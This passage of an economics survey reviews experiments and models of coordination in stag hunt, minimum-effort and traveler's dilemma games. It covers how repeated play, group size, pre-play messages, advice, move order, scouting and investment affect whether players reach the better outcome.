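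Basu's deeper puzzle is about two ruthless players, each certain that the other reasons perfectly. If Basu is right that even they would claim something in the 90s, error cannot explain their high claims. As the error rate approaches zero, a quantal response equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium, which in the traveler's dilemma is a claim of 2.

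## How repeated play and group size change the outcome

Basu's two ruthless travelers choose their claims by reasoning before the game begins. People who play many rounds can instead respond to what their partners have done. The outcome then depends on the group's first choices and on how many members must choose the jointly better option at the same time.

### Three stag hunts with the same threshold

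The stag hunt with payoffs of 45, 40, 20 and 0 was one of three that Battalio and colleagues compared. In all three, *a* is 45, *d* is 0 and the belief threshold is 0.8. Only *b* and *c* differ. If a player thinks the other hunts stag with probability *p*, the average payoff from stag exceeds the average payoff from hare by

((*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*)) × (*p* − 0.8).

The first factor is 50, 25 or 15 points, depending on the game. It determines how much a player loses by choosing the worse reply, a loss that Battalio and colleagues call the optimization premium.

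Twenty-four groups of eight each played one of three stag hunt games for 75 rounds with changing partners. In the first round, 63 percent of players chose stag. Stag is the better reply only when more than 80 percent choose it, so hare was already the better reply in all three games, though its advantage differed between them.

| *b* | *c* | First factor | Loss from stag if 63% of others hunt it | Chose stag at the end |
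|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 40 | 50 | 8.50 | 5% |
| 40 | 20 | 25 | 4.25 | 25% |
| 42 | 12 | 15 | 2.55 | 44% |

The more payoff people lost by choosing a poor reply, the more thoroughly they abandoned stag. We would expect this under the logit rule, in which people make a mistake less often when it loses them more.

Only three of the 24 groups reached the stag equilibrium. In a group of eight, stag is everyone's best reply only if at least seven people choose it. If each person had independently started with stag with probability 0.63, about one group in seven, or three or four of the 24, would have had that many stag hunters in the first round. Chance in the first round could therefore account for all three successes, although a group can also cross the threshold later.

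The three games also differ in how much a player loses by ending up in the hare equilibrium, which makes the result harder to interpret. The loss is 5 points out of 45 where *c* is 40, 25 points where *c* is 20 and 33 points where *c* is 12. People gave up on stag most often in the game where they lost least by doing so. In the 2022 experiment that held *a* − *b* and *c* − *d* fixed, people hunted stag more often when the stag equilibrium was much better than the hare equilibrium. That effect could explain some or all of the pattern in the table.

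An experimenter could separate the two explanations by fixing the equilibrium payoffs at 45 and 20 and changing only *b* and *d*. With *b* = 35 and *d* = −20, for example, the threshold is still 0.8 but the first factor rises from 25 to 50. If players chose stag less often, the larger penalty for a poor reply would be the more likely cause, although the possible loss of 20 could also deter them.

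How often players chose stag is also a poor guide to their earnings. By the end, players in the game with the largest premium were earning about 38 points a round, because two hare hunters get 40 each. Players in the game with the smallest premium were earning at most 27, even assuming that every group had settled on a single choice.

### Selection by rare mistakes

Battalio and colleagues watched groups for 75 rounds. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, asked what happens over an unlimited number of rounds. In their model, members of a population move toward whichever choice is currently doing better, but occasionally someone switches at random. Peyton Young published a closely related theory the same year.

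Suppose 100 people play the game with payoffs of 45, 40, 20 and 0, and everyone is hunting stag. In each round, people choose the best reply to the previous round's choices, unless they make a mistake. If 19 people choose hare by mistake, stag is still the best reply and the population recovers. If 20 do, only 79 of the 99 others hunt stag from each remaining stag hunter's point of view, just under the 80 percent needed to make stag the best reply. Those stag hunters switch to hare, and the rest soon follow. Once everyone is hunting hare, returning to stag takes about 80 mistakes in the same round.

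If each person has a 5 percent chance of a mistake, 20 or more people err together about once in ten million rounds, while 80 or more err together about once in 10^84 rounds. The ratio between these frequencies grows as mistakes become rarer. In the long run the population therefore spends almost all its time at hare, even if it started at stag. Mailath and colleagues prove that the long-run outcome is the risk-dominant equilibrium in symmetric two-by-two games with two strict equilibria.

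However, a population may never reach its long-run equilibrium. One that played once a day and made mistakes 5 percent of the time would take about 26,000 years, on average, to leave the stag equilibrium. Until then, the outcome would depend on where the population started, so one that began by hunting stag would keep doing so.

Smaller groups switch between hunting stag and hunting hare much faster. In a group of eight, two mistakes in one round are enough to end stag hunting, because each of the other six then sees only five of seven people hunt stag. With the same 5 percent chance of error, this happens in about one round in 17, if everyone responds at once to what the whole group did. Returning to stag takes seven mistakes in one round, which happens about once in 170 million rounds.

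Large populations can also change quickly if people deal only with their neighbours, as Glenn Ellison showed in 1993. In a circle of stag hunters who each play with the person on either side, two neighbours who switch to hare by mistake are enough to convert everyone, provided hare is the best reply to one stag neighbour and one hare neighbour. The hunters next to the pair face that mix, so they switch too, and the change passes around the circle. A few stag hunters among hare hunters cannot spread in this way, because those at the edge of the cluster face the same mix and switch to hare.

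The prediction also depends on mistakes being equally likely in both equilibria. If people erred 10 percent of the time when everyone hunted hare, but less than 0.01 percent of the time when everyone hunted stag, 80 mistakes while hunting hare would be more likely than 20 while hunting stag, and the population would spend most of its time hunting stag. People might well be more careful when they are doing well, but in this example they would have to err less than a thousandth as often.

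The number of mistakes needed depends only on the belief threshold, so the basic theory makes the same prediction for all three games that Battalio and colleagues ran. The prediction fits the general drift to hare but not the differences in results between the games.

### More hunters and more levels of effort

Cooperation is harder in a stag hunt with many players, because one hunter who leaves his post spoils the hunt for everybody. Economists study this with the minimum-effort game, which extends the effort game that Schmutzler describes to any number of players. Each player's payoff increases with the lowest effort in the group and decreases with their own effort.

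van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, ran the classic experiment with students at Texas A&M University. Efforts ran from 1 to 7. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own. This table gives the payoffs in dollars for three of the seven levels.

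| Own effort | Group's lowest effort is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| **4** | – | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| **1** | – | – | 0.70 |

Any outcome in which all players choose the same effort is again an equilibrium, and equilibria with higher effort are better for everyone. Any two effort levels form a stag hunt. For efforts of 7 and 1, the payoffs are *a* = 1.30, *b* = *c* = 0.70 and *d* = 0.10, so the threshold is one half. With two players, the high effort is worth choosing if the other player is at least 50 percent likely to choose it. With 15 players, it is worth choosing only if there is at least a 50 percent chance that all 14 others choose it. If they choose independently, each must be about 95 percent likely to do so.

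Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes groups of 14 to 16 students whose efforts were widely scattered at first and then fell. Within ten rounds, 72 percent of players had reached an effort of 1. The experimenters next made effort free, so that choosing 7 could never earn a player less than choosing a lower effort. Then 84 percent immediately chose 7, and by the fifth round 96 percent did. When the cost returned, efforts fell again, and 84 percent of players reached 1 within five rounds. The students evidently understood the payoffs but lowered their efforts because they could not count on everyone else.

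Some of the same students then played in pairs with the original payoffs. When the pairs stayed together, 90 percent of players reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds, even though they had just been through two collapses. When partners changed every round, efforts drifted with no clear trend. This drift fits a threshold of exactly one half, where a slight change in a player's belief can reverse the best reply. In a lasting pair, it can also be worth choosing 7 for a few rounds to show the other player that it is safe.

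Crawford explains the difference between large groups and pairs by how well a good equilibrium survives when a few people abandon it. When a large population meets in random pairs, a few players who switch to low effort hardly change anyone's expected payoff, so high effort remains the best reply. When the whole group plays together and payoffs depend on the lowest effort, a single player who switches makes low effort the best reply for everyone. In the terms of Mailath and colleagues, one mistake is enough to move a group of any size out of the good equilibrium.

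The same researchers also ran a version in which payoffs depended on the group's median effort, which one player in a group of nine can seldom move far. Almost every group converged within ten rounds on its first-round median, and efforts did not collapse. The comparison is imperfect because players could lose more than a dollar by straying far from the median, while nobody could lose money in the version based on minimum effort.

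The cost of effort affects people's choices even in a single round. *An Application of Evolutionary Game Theory to Social Dilemmas* (Iyer, Reyes and Killingback, 2014) describes a test by Goeree and Holt in which pairs of people chose efforts from 110 to 170. Each player earned the lower of the two efforts, minus a cost of 0.1 or 0.9 per unit of their own effort. With only two players, the higher of any two effort levels is the better choice if the probability that the other player also chooses it, rather than the lower one, exceeds the cost per unit. That probability must be above 10% at the low cost and above 90% at the high cost. Most people chose efforts close to 170 at the low cost and the lowest possible effort at the high cost.

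### Whether coordination failure is common

In his 2003 textbook on experiments with games, Colin Camerer concluded that "coordination failure is common." But Devetag and Ortmann (2006) reviewed the evidence in *When and Why?* and concluded that failure is probably "the exception rather than the rule", both in the laboratory and outside it.

Other laboratories have repeated the early finding that effort collapses in the minimum-effort game, using groups of 6 to 14 people. But many changes to the design prevent or soften the collapse. Efforts rise when the payoff from the best equilibrium goes up or the cost of effort goes down. They also rise when experimenters spread the same money over more rounds, which makes each attempt at high effort cheaper. Keeping partners together helps too. In a stag hunt experiment by Clark and Sefton, 60 percent of players chose stag in the first round when they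 knew they would keep the same partner, compared with 30 percent when partners changed. The players had no experience of the game yet, so the difference must have come from what they hoped to achieve in later rounds.

Part of the disagreement is over the term "coordination failure", which can mean that players fail to reach any equilibrium or that they reach one when a better one was available. A group in which everyone hunts hare has failed only in the second sense, which is the usual one in this literature.

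Devetag and Ortmann show that experimenters can nearly always find a way to avoid coordination failure, but not that such failure is rare. Its frequency in a survey depends on which designs researchers chose to run. In the stag hunts that Silva later pooled, none of which made stag risk dominant, most sessions ended with at least half the players choosing hare. Devetag and Ortmann's claim about life outside the laboratory has less support. They argue that repetition and communication make experiments more like the real world, but concede that few researchers had tried to match experimental games to real situations.

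Evidence on the optimization premium is conflicting. Clark, Kay and Sefton compared two stag hunts over ten rounds with changing partners and saw no difference in outcomes. The payoffs were 1,000, 800, 800 and 0 in one game and 1,000, 900, 700 and 0 in the other. But the first factor of the premium formula is 1,000 in one game and 800 in the other, a much smaller contrast than the 50 and 15 in Battalio and colleagues' games. The thresholds also differ slightly, at 0.8 and 0.875. An effect of the size that Battalio and colleagues found could easily have gone unnoticed.

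### Whether good precedents carry over

The experiment that most impressed Devetag and Ortmann was by Rankin, van Huyck and Battalio, who kept groups of eight together for 75 rounds and changed the stag hunt each round. Stag paid 1 if both players hunted it and 0 otherwise, while hare paid a fraction drawn at random each round. The experimenters also shuffled the labels so that players couldn't just keep choosing "the top row".

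In these games, the belief threshold equals the hare payoff. When the threshold was above one half, players chose stag 65 percent of the time in the first ten rounds and about 90 percent in the last ten. When it was below one half, the share rose from 85 percent to almost 100. But in the 1992 experiment, where hare always paid 0.8 of the stag payoff, stag almost disappeared. One possible reason for the difference is that people in these games could not learn which row was safe and had to look for a general rule. Stag was the better choice on both payoff and risk in about half the rounds, which gave an early advantage to a rule of choosing the larger payoff.

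The economists John Van Huyck and David Cooper bet 5 dollars on whether people who had learned to hunt stag would also succeed in a harder game, the eight-person minimum-effort game. Van Huyck expected them to succeed, and Cooper expected them to fail. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) report in *Coordination and Transfer* that two groups of eight settled on stag, then sank rapidly to the lowest effort in the new game. If each person has an 80 percent chance of applying what they learned in the stag hunt, a player can be 80 percent confident in a single partner, but the chance that all seven others will apply it is only 21 percent.

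Cooper and van Huyck thought the test had been too demanding, so they designed a less demanding one, which Cooper completed after van Huyck's death. Players chose numbers from 1 to 7, and each did best by matching a particular rank among the other seven players' choices, such as the lowest or the fourth lowest. Higher numbers paid more if others chose them too. The rank changed at random over 14 games, so only some were as unforgiving as the minimum-effort game. People who had first played the 75 stag hunts chose higher numbers than people who had not, and the highest choices came from groups that had settled on stag. Their first few choices in the stag hunts predicted little, so the effect came from something they had learned during those games rather than from a trusting disposition they already had.

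Carrying lessons from one game to another can also lower earnings. Among people with no stag hunt experience, those who faced a changing rank chose lower numbers than those whose rank stayed the same, especially in the easier games. They relied too heavily on what had happened at one rank when choosing at another.

According to Cooper and Van Huyck, most other studies also find that good precedents help. Roberto Weber started minimum-effort groups small, where high effort is easy, and added members gradually, and the groups kept their efforts up as they grew. Brandts and Cooper temporarily made high effort more rewarding, and efforts stayed above their old level after the payoffs went back. The free-effort rounds that van Huyck and colleagues inserted had no such effect, probably because choosing 7 in those rounds took no trust in others, so seeing others choose it was weak evidence of what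 they would do once effort became costly again.

### Varied claims in the traveler's dilemma

The traveler's dilemma has no good equilibrium for a group to settle on, so some researchers have used evolutionary simulations to study how players can keep making high claims while adjusting toward whatever pays best.

In one of the models Ramírez and colleagues used to simulate Basu's game, each claim's share of a very large population grows when it earns more than the average. Without any random choices, the population descends to a claim of 2 at every penalty. High claims can survive if a fraction *q* of new players ignore what has succeeded and choose some other claim at random, because these players give high claimants someone to earn money from. For penalties up to about 20, high claims survive when the penalty is below about 50 times the square root of *q*. At Basu's penalty of 2, about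 one new player in 600 choosing at random would be enough to sustain them, while a penalty of 10 would need one in 25.

Random claims have this effect only if they are far from the common ones. In the second model, 100 players reproduce in proportion to their success, and a newcomer's claim sometimes differs from its predecessor's by a limited amount. Claims rise only if such changes are both frequent and large, because when newcomers try only nearby claims, the only ones that do better are those that undercut the common claim.

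The third model has just two players. From time to time, one of them draws a claim at random and works out what it would have paid against the other's current claim. The more it would have paid compared with the player's own current claim, the more likely the player is to switch to it. If both claims would have paid the same, the chance of switching is one half.

Suppose Lucy claims 96 and Pete claims 50, with a penalty of 2. Pete gets 52, and any of the 50 higher claims would have paid him more. Lucy gets 48. Only the four claims from 47 to 50 would have paid her more, and any other claim above 50 would have paid her the same. In later rounds, Pete is likely to raise his claim, while Lucy tries various high claims until she happens on one of those four. In general, if the penalty is R, the traveler with the higher claim can gain by switching to any of 2*R lower claims, as long as the range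 extends that far down. With a penalty of 50, every claim from 2 to 50 would pay Lucy more, so she would probably lower her claim.

In the simulations, claims in this model keep fluctuating near the top when the penalty is low. Ramírez and colleagues stress that the players need not make errors, as they do under the logit rule, because the variety in claims comes from the alternatives they consider. They conclude that diversity, meaning the presence of claims that are not the best available, keeps claims high in all three models.

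Iyer and colleagues reach high claims by another route. They let claims take any value and assume that travelers sometimes misjudge the other's claim or make a slightly different claim than they intended. These errors blur the payoffs, so that a traveler who claims a little less than the other only probably gets the bonus. Suppose both make the same claim and Lucy raises hers slightly. Half the time she still counts as the lower claimant, so she gains 50 cents per extra dollar on average. But she is now more likely to be the higher claimant, which costs her 2*R*. If that likelihood rises by *f* for each extra dollar, her net gain per dollar is

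1/2 − 2*Rf*.

Claims rise if the formula gives a positive value and fall if it gives a negative one. If *f* is 0.05, or five percentage points per dollar, they rise at any penalty below 5 and fall at any penalty above it. Because the formula does not contain the claim, claims move all the way to the top or bottom of the range, wherever they start. In the Virginia experiment, by contrast, claims stayed in the middle of the range at penalties of 20 and 25.

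When Iyer and colleagues removed the blurring, simulated claims stayed low at every penalty, even though mutation kept introducing new claims. This result may still be consistent with the idea that diversity alone is enough. Their mutations came from a bell curve centred on an existing claim, so most new claims would have been close to existing ones, and Ramírez and colleagues also found that small changes leave a population at the bottom of the range of claims.

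For two players in the minimum-effort game, the same calculation gives 1/2 minus the cost of effort, however large the errors are. Efforts should rise when the cost is below 1/2 and fall when it is above, which fits the results for costs of 0.1 and 0.9. Neither set of simulations used parameters estimated from people's choices, so they agree with the experiments on direction but not on amounts.

### Slow learners in a repeated stag hunt

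Errors and slow adjustment can also help two players find the better equilibrium of a stag hunt, according to *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026). In its simulations, hare always earns 1, and stag earns more, but only if both players choose it. The players do not know these payoffs. Each starts with an even chance of choosing either, and after every round becomes more likely to repeat the choice just made, in proportion to what that choice has earned so far.

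At the fastest learning rate, with stag worth 4, two players who both happen to choose stag in the first round will choose it forever. A player who chooses hare goes from a 50 to a 62.5 percent chance of choosing it again. Since hare is always rewarded and stag only when the other player joins in, many pairs get stuck on hare before learning what stag is worth. About half of the simulated pairs end up on stag and half on hare. When both players learn at a tenth of that speed, about 90 percent of pairs end up on stag, because chance results in early rounds count for less. Fast learners also do better if they choose the opposite of what they intended 20 to 30 percent of the time, since this gives them more chances to hunt stag together.

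The study compares its model with an experiment in which 45 pairs of people played 5,186 rounds. Each person moved a mouse across a screen toward one of two rewards without being told what they were worth. Both people chose the stag in 56 percent of rounds, both chose the hare in 27 percent, and they chose differently in 17 percent. *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* presents the majority for stag as support for the model. But 56 percent is closer to the 50 percent the model gives for fast learners who make no mistakes than to the 90 percent it gives for slow learners. In the model, the two members of each pair also always end up making the same choice, whereas the experiment's figures include rounds in which people were still exploring.

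The simulated players also choose without seeing each other, while the people could watch their partner's mouse and change direction. Most pairs settled on an outcome within a second, so a player could follow a partner toward the stag at little risk.

This stag hunt is also not a hard one. Stag is worth four times as much as hare, so it is the better choice whenever the chance that the partner also picks stag is above 0.25. That makes stag risk dominant, although the study describes hare as the risk-dominant choice. The fixed pairs in van Huyck and colleagues' experiment faced a threshold of 0.5, and 90 percent of those players reached the best joint outcome. They knew the payoffs from the start, which may have helped them more than watching a partner's mouse helped the players in this study.

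## Talk, observation and investment before the choice

The pairs who moved a mouse toward the stag could watch each other do it. Hunters who choose without seeing each other may still be able to talk first, inspect each other's equipment or put money into the hunt. These steps can only change what the players expect of each other or what they earn if they succeed, and don't force anyone to hunt stag.

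### When a promise is worth believing

Economists call a message cheap talk if neither sending it nor breaking it carries a penalty. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin call such a message self-committing if the sender would want to keep to it once the listener believed it. A promise to hunt stag is self-committing in every stag hunt. If the listener believes it and hunts stag, the speaker gets *a* by keeping the promise and *b* by breaking it, which are 45 and 40 in the running example.

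In 1990 Robert Aumann argued that this is not enough. In his example *a* = 9, *b* = 8, *c* = 7 and *d* = 0. A player who means to hunt hare gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 otherwise, and so also gains by promising stag. Honest and dishonest speakers send the same message, so an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do" (Aumann, quoted in Charness 2000, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*).

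Aumann's argument applies whenever *b* exceeds *c*. In the running example, a hare hunter who talks the other into hunting stag gets 40 instead of 20. In Skyrms's basic game, *b* and *c* are both 3, so a hare hunter has nothing to gain by lying. If *b* is lower than *c*, a hare hunter wants the other to hunt hare too and has good reason to say so.

Farrell replied that the order of decisions matters. He found Aumann's argument compelling for a player who chooses an action before a message, but much less clear for one who speaks first. Someone who has promised to hunt stag and expects the listener to believe it does best to hunt stag. Charness points out that both views are internally consistent, since speakers have no reason to mean promises that listeners ignore, but do best to keep promises that listeners trust. Whether people trust each other's messages is therefore itself a coordination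 problem, with a good and a bad solution.

In the traveler's dilemma, a promise to claim 100 is not even self-committing. If Pete believes it, he writes 99, and Lucy's best response to 99 is 98. With a penalty of 2, she gets 97 by keeping her promise and 100 by breaking it. With a penalty of *R*, she gains 2*R* − 1 dollars by breaking it, which is 99 dollars when *R* is 50. No promise to claim more than 2 is self-committing. Aumann's objection also applies, because Lucy wants Pete to claim a high amount whatever she plans to write.

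### Stag hunts with messages

The 1992 experiment in which stag hunting almost died out also had versions with messages (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, *Communication in Coordination Games*). Two stag hunters earned 1,000 each, a lone stag hunter earned 0, and a hare hunter earned 800 whatever the other player did, so a hare hunter had no reason to lie. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, both players hunted stag 0 percent of the time without messages, 53 percent when one player could announce a choice, and 90 percent when both could. Two-way messages probably worked better because a lone speaker still has to guess whether the listener was convinced.

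Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested Aumann's argument by comparing two games with and without messages between the players. One game had the payoffs above. In the other they were 1,000, 900, 700 and 0, so a hare hunter gained 200 by persuading the other player to hunt stag. In the sessions with messages, pairs of University of Manchester students each typed what they intended to choose before choosing, knowing from the instructions that they did not have to stick to it.

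Messages raised the share of pairs hunting stag together from 2 to 70 percent in the first game, but only from 5.5 to 18.5 percent in the second. People announced stag about equally often in both games, more than 80 percent of the time. But when both players had announced stag, they hunted it together on 137 of 148 occasions in the first game and only 32 of 130 in the second. Even then, a player in the second game hunted stag only about half the time, far below the belief threshold of 0.875, so the most profitable plan was the one Aumann described, to announce stag and hunt hare.

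In a third game, with payoffs of 1,000, 700, 900 and 0, players had no reason to lie, because a hare hunter did better when the partner also hunted hare. Yet only about half of the announcements were for stag, and play settled on hare. Pairs kept 21 of their 22 agreements to hunt hare and 18 of their 25 agreements to hunt stag, so believable messages helped them coordinate, but not necessarily on the better equilibrium. Clark and Sefton's team suspected that 1,000 was too little above 900 to justify the risk of hunting stag. They estimated that announcing stag would have been the better plan only if the payoff when both hunted hare had been below about 850.

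Charness found much more trust at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. In each pair, one player marked an intended choice on a slip of paper, which the other read before both chose. Hunting stag together paid each player 90, hunting hare against a stag hunter paid 80, and hunting hare together paid 70. Hunting stag alone paid 50, 10 or 0, which gives belief thresholds of 0.67, 0.86 and 0.88. Aumann's argument applies to all three games, but senders promised stag in 95 percent of messages, and both players hunted it 86 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent without messages. The rate was nearly the same in all three games. Senders who promised stag hunted it 94 percent of the time, so receivers did better by hunting stag too, even at the highest threshold.

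People might have kept these promises only because they had put them in writing. To check, Charness ran the same procedure with a prisoner's dilemma, where lying was profitable. In 79 percent of cases senders promised to cooperate, but only about a tenth of those who promised did.

Another version tested Farrell's point about the order of decisions. Senders had to fix their choice before they wrote the message, and listeners knew this. Both players hunted stag in 38 percent of cases, a statistically significant drop from 86 percent. Of the six groups, two hunted stag nearly all the time, two soon hunted almost only hare, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. It is less certain whether messages written after the choice are better than none, because a strict test that counts each group as one observation found no significant difference.

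The table shows the percentage of the time that both players hunted stag. The last two rows cover sessions in which Charness used the other experimenters' payoffs with his own one-way written messages.

| Experiment | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | No messages | One-way | Two-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues, last 11 rounds | 1,000, 800, 800, 0 | 0 | 53 | 90 |
| Clark and colleagues, first game | 1,000, 800, 800, 0 | 2 | – | 70 |
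| Clark and colleagues, second game | 1,000, 900, 700, 0 | 5.5 | – | 18.5 |
| Charness, three games | 90, 80, 70, and 50, 10 or 0 | 16 | 86 | – |
| Charness, first repeat | 1,000, 800, 800, 0 | – | 72 | – |
| Charness, second repeat | 1,000, 900, 700, 0 | – | 84 | – |

With the same payoffs of 1,000, 900, 700 and 0, pairs succeeded 84 percent of the time in Barcelona and 18.5 percent in Manchester, so payoffs alone cannot explain how well talk works. Charness suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, that writing may carry more weight than a message on a computer screen, and that the two groups of students may have differed in what they thought others would believe, but he could not tell which mattered. The last possibility fits the idea that trust in messages sustains itself, since players were right to trust messages in Barcelona and to distrust them in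 Manchester. Aumann showed that rational players may ignore a promise to hunt stag, but the Barcelona results show that they need not.

The option to send a message may help players coordinate even when neither uses it. In *Pre-play communication with forgone costly messages*, Blume, Kriss and Weber (2025) let stag hunt players pay to send a message. A small charge sharply reduced the number of messages, but pairs could still reach the better equilibrium about as often as when messages were free. The researchers explain this by forward induction, which means treating a player's earlier decisions as evidence of what they intend to do next. For example, someone who pays for a message presumably expects to earn more than they would have by choosing hare without sending one.

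### Messages and advice in the traveler's dilemma

Basu thought that players could sustain high claims only as long as "high" stayed vague. Chakravarty, Dechenaux and Roy (2010), in *Ill-defined versus precise pre-play communication in the traveler's dilemma*, tested the related idea that vague messages might help players cooperate where exact ones would not. They found instead that cooperation was highest when players could send exact numbers. People who received a vague message cooperated more than people who received none, but the option of sending vague messages did not raise cooperation much overall.

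A promise to claim an exact amount can raise claims even if nobody takes it literally. If Lucy says she will claim 100 dollars, Pete may claim 99. If she expects that, she claims 98, and the pair still collects 196 of the possible 200 dollars. The promise fails completely only if both players continue this reasoning for dozens more steps, which few people do.

Advice from a third party avoids Aumann's objection, because the adviser gains nothing by misleading anyone. In *The Effects of Common Advice on One-shot Traveler’s Dilemma Games*, Capra, Cabrera and Gómez (2003) had people play once, with or without expert advice, and report that claims simulated with a model of noisy introspection were consistent with the data. In theory, though, an adviser can do no more than a mediator, and selfish travelers who are free to ignore the advice still claim 2.

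### Moving first without being seen

The 2025 experiment at the Claremont Colleges, in which claims ran from 4 to 8 with a penalty of 1, had a second version where one traveler claimed first and the other then claimed without knowing the first amount. Standard theory predicts that the order makes no difference, because both players have the same information as if they had claimed at the same time.

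People may nevertheless act as if a hidden first move were visible, which the economist Colin Camerer called virtual observability. In Weber and colleagues' 2004 formal version, players work out what would happen if the first move were visible, and play that way if the result is also an equilibrium of the actual game. In a stag hunt, a visible first hunter would choose stag because the second would follow. Both hunting stag is also an equilibrium when the first move is hidden, so the order of moves alone should favour it. Weber and colleagues found effects of timing in coordination games that depend on the weakest player, such as the minimum-effort game.

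The traveler's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so this reasoning cannot select another. Capra and colleagues therefore also considered a looser version, in which the first traveler acts as if the second could see the first's claim, even though the result is not an equilibrium. The first traveler expects to be undercut by 0.5 whatever the claim, and so claims the maximum of 8, which would pay 7.5 − 1 = 6.5. The second traveler would then claim 7.5.

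The first travelers did the reverse, claiming 5.57 on average, compared with 6.14 for the second travelers. The minimum was chosen by 37 percent of first travelers and 15 percent of second travelers. Everybody also played the simultaneous version, so each person's claims in the two versions can be compared. Among first travelers, 33 percent claimed less when they moved first than when both moved together, and 19 percent claimed more. Second travelers showed no clear change. The overall average was 5.86 when travelers moved in sequence and 5.94 when they moved together, which is not a significant difference.

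Capra and colleagues suggest that going first makes people think harder about the strategy, which in this game brings them closer to the equilibrium. The evidence for a change within the same person is modest, because first travelers' claims fell by only 0.27 on average, a drop significant at the 5 percent level in a one-sided test. Nothing in the results suggests that the order of moves helps the travelers if neither can see the other's claim.

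### Seeing each other prepare

*Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2026) models a stag hunt in which each hunter prepares for stag or hare, then gets a sign of what the other has prepared. A hunter carrying a rabbit net, for example, is probably not going after a stag. The sign is sometimes wrong. If both hunters are content, they carry out their plans. If either objects, both return to the preparation stage, and the delay makes the eventual payoffs slightly less valuable. In Kuhle's example, a hunter who sees the wrong equipment makes enough noise to scare off every animal, so the hunt has to start again.

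If nobody makes mistakes, this changes little, because a hunter who always expects the other to hunt hare has no reason to look for anything else. But if hunters occasionally prepare for stag by mistake, a hunter can prepare for stag every time and go ahead only after seeing a sign that the other has done so too. Waiting for such a mistake is worthwhile if the signs are reliable and each delay reduces the payoff only slightly.

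In the running example, with payoffs of 45, 40, 20 and 0, suppose the other hunter normally prepares for hare, prepares for stag by mistake 5 percent of the time, and never restarts. Hunting hare at once pays 21 on average. If signs are right 99 percent of the time and each restart reduces the payoffs by 1 percent, waiting for a stag sign and then hunting stag pays about 33 and takes 17 attempts on average. Waiting pays only about 14 if signs are right 90 percent of the time, and about 15 if signs are right 99 percent of the time but each restart reduces the payoffs by 10 percent. In this example, waiting is better than hunting hare at once only if signs are reliable and restarts reduce the payoffs very little.

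Kuhle proves that, given such mistakes, the probability that the hunters end up hunting stag together approaches one in every equilibrium as signs become exact and restarts free, even if hare is risk dominant. Neither hunter needs to be able to commit. In several earlier models, one player's preparation was locked in for a while, so the other could safely follow it. Here both hunters can change their minds, but a hunter who has prepared for hare can pass for a stag hunter only when the sign is wrong, whereas with cheap talk anybody can claim to be hunting stag.

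The result depends on each hunter being able to stop the hunt. A hare hunter who sees that the other has prepared for stag would like to go ahead immediately and collect 40 instead of 20. If hunters can force the plans through at no cost, all the equilibria of the ordinary stag hunt return. Stag is selected again if forcing costs more than *b*, the most that a hare hunter could gain from it. At lower costs the hare equilibrium can survive. The need for this veto limits how widely the model applies. Kuhle mentions crowds waiting outside a bank as an example of visible preparation, but a depositor who sees the crowd cannot stop the others from withdrawing. The model has not yet been tested experimentally, and it assumes that mistakes are independent from one attempt to the next. If some people were more inclined to hunt stag, their past behaviour would reveal it, and others might force the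 hunt to exploit them.

### Investing in the hunt

Partners can also invest to raise the payoff from hunting the stag before they decide whether to hunt it. Gill, Prowse and Reddinger (2025) studied this in *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* with 606 students at Purdue University. Each student played eight paid matches of three rounds, changing partners after each match. In every round, each player decided whether to spend 15 points on the team's skill, saw the partner's decision, and then chose a team task or an individual task.

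The individual task always paid 73. The team task paid 17 to a player who chose it alone and, at first, 87 to each player if both chose it. These payoffs make the game a stag hunt with a threshold of 0.8. Each investment raised the 87 by *g* points for the rest of the match, where *g* varied between matches from 2 to 20. If both players invest in the first round when *g* is 10, the team task pays 107 and the threshold falls to 0.62. When *g* is 20, it pays 127 and the threshold falls to 0.51.

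An investment helps both players, but only the investor gives up the 15 points it requires. If *k* rounds remain, including the current one, it returns *gk* points to each player. Investing is worthwhile for the pair if 2*gk* is at least 15, but a selfish player who expects the team task throughout invests only if *gk* is at least 15. When *g* is 10, for example, an investment in the last round returns 20 points to the pair but only 10 to the investor, who loses 5 overall. Even a pair that always hunts the stag will therefore tend to stop investing too early.

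Students invested 65 percent of the time and chose the team task 86 percent of the time. Only 43 percent of matches were fully efficient, with every worthwhile investment made and both players always choosing the team task. The investment rate rose by about four percentage points for each extra point of *g* and fell by about eight from one round to the next, roughly as the theory predicts. Gill and colleagues found that investing made a player's partner more likely to choose the team task in the same round. An investment is a more convincing signal than a free message because the investor gains only if both players choose the team task, and someone who plans to work alone would lose 15 points by investing.

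It is harder to say how much of the 86 percent is due to investment. Students chose the team task only modestly more often when investments were worth more. They had already practised on seven ordinary stag hunts, and they kept the same partner for three rounds, which helps even without investment. Pairs were also about five percentage points more likely to reach full efficiency if their average score on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes was one standard deviation higher. The difference was about seven points for a score based on how readily they had chosen stag in the practice games.

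### Why the travelers gain less

Messages and visible preparations make a hunter more confident that the other will hunt stag. Investment lowers the confidence a hunter needs to choose stag, and it may also raise confidence by acting as a signal. Once both hunters are confident enough, they will hunt stag without further inducement.

The travelers would undercut each other however confident each was that the other would claim 100. The experiment with exact messages suggests that better beliefs about each other's claims can still bring both of them most of the money when the penalty is small. Such beliefs help less when the penalty is large, because a traveler who trusts a promise to claim 100 can then lose far more to a partner who undercuts.

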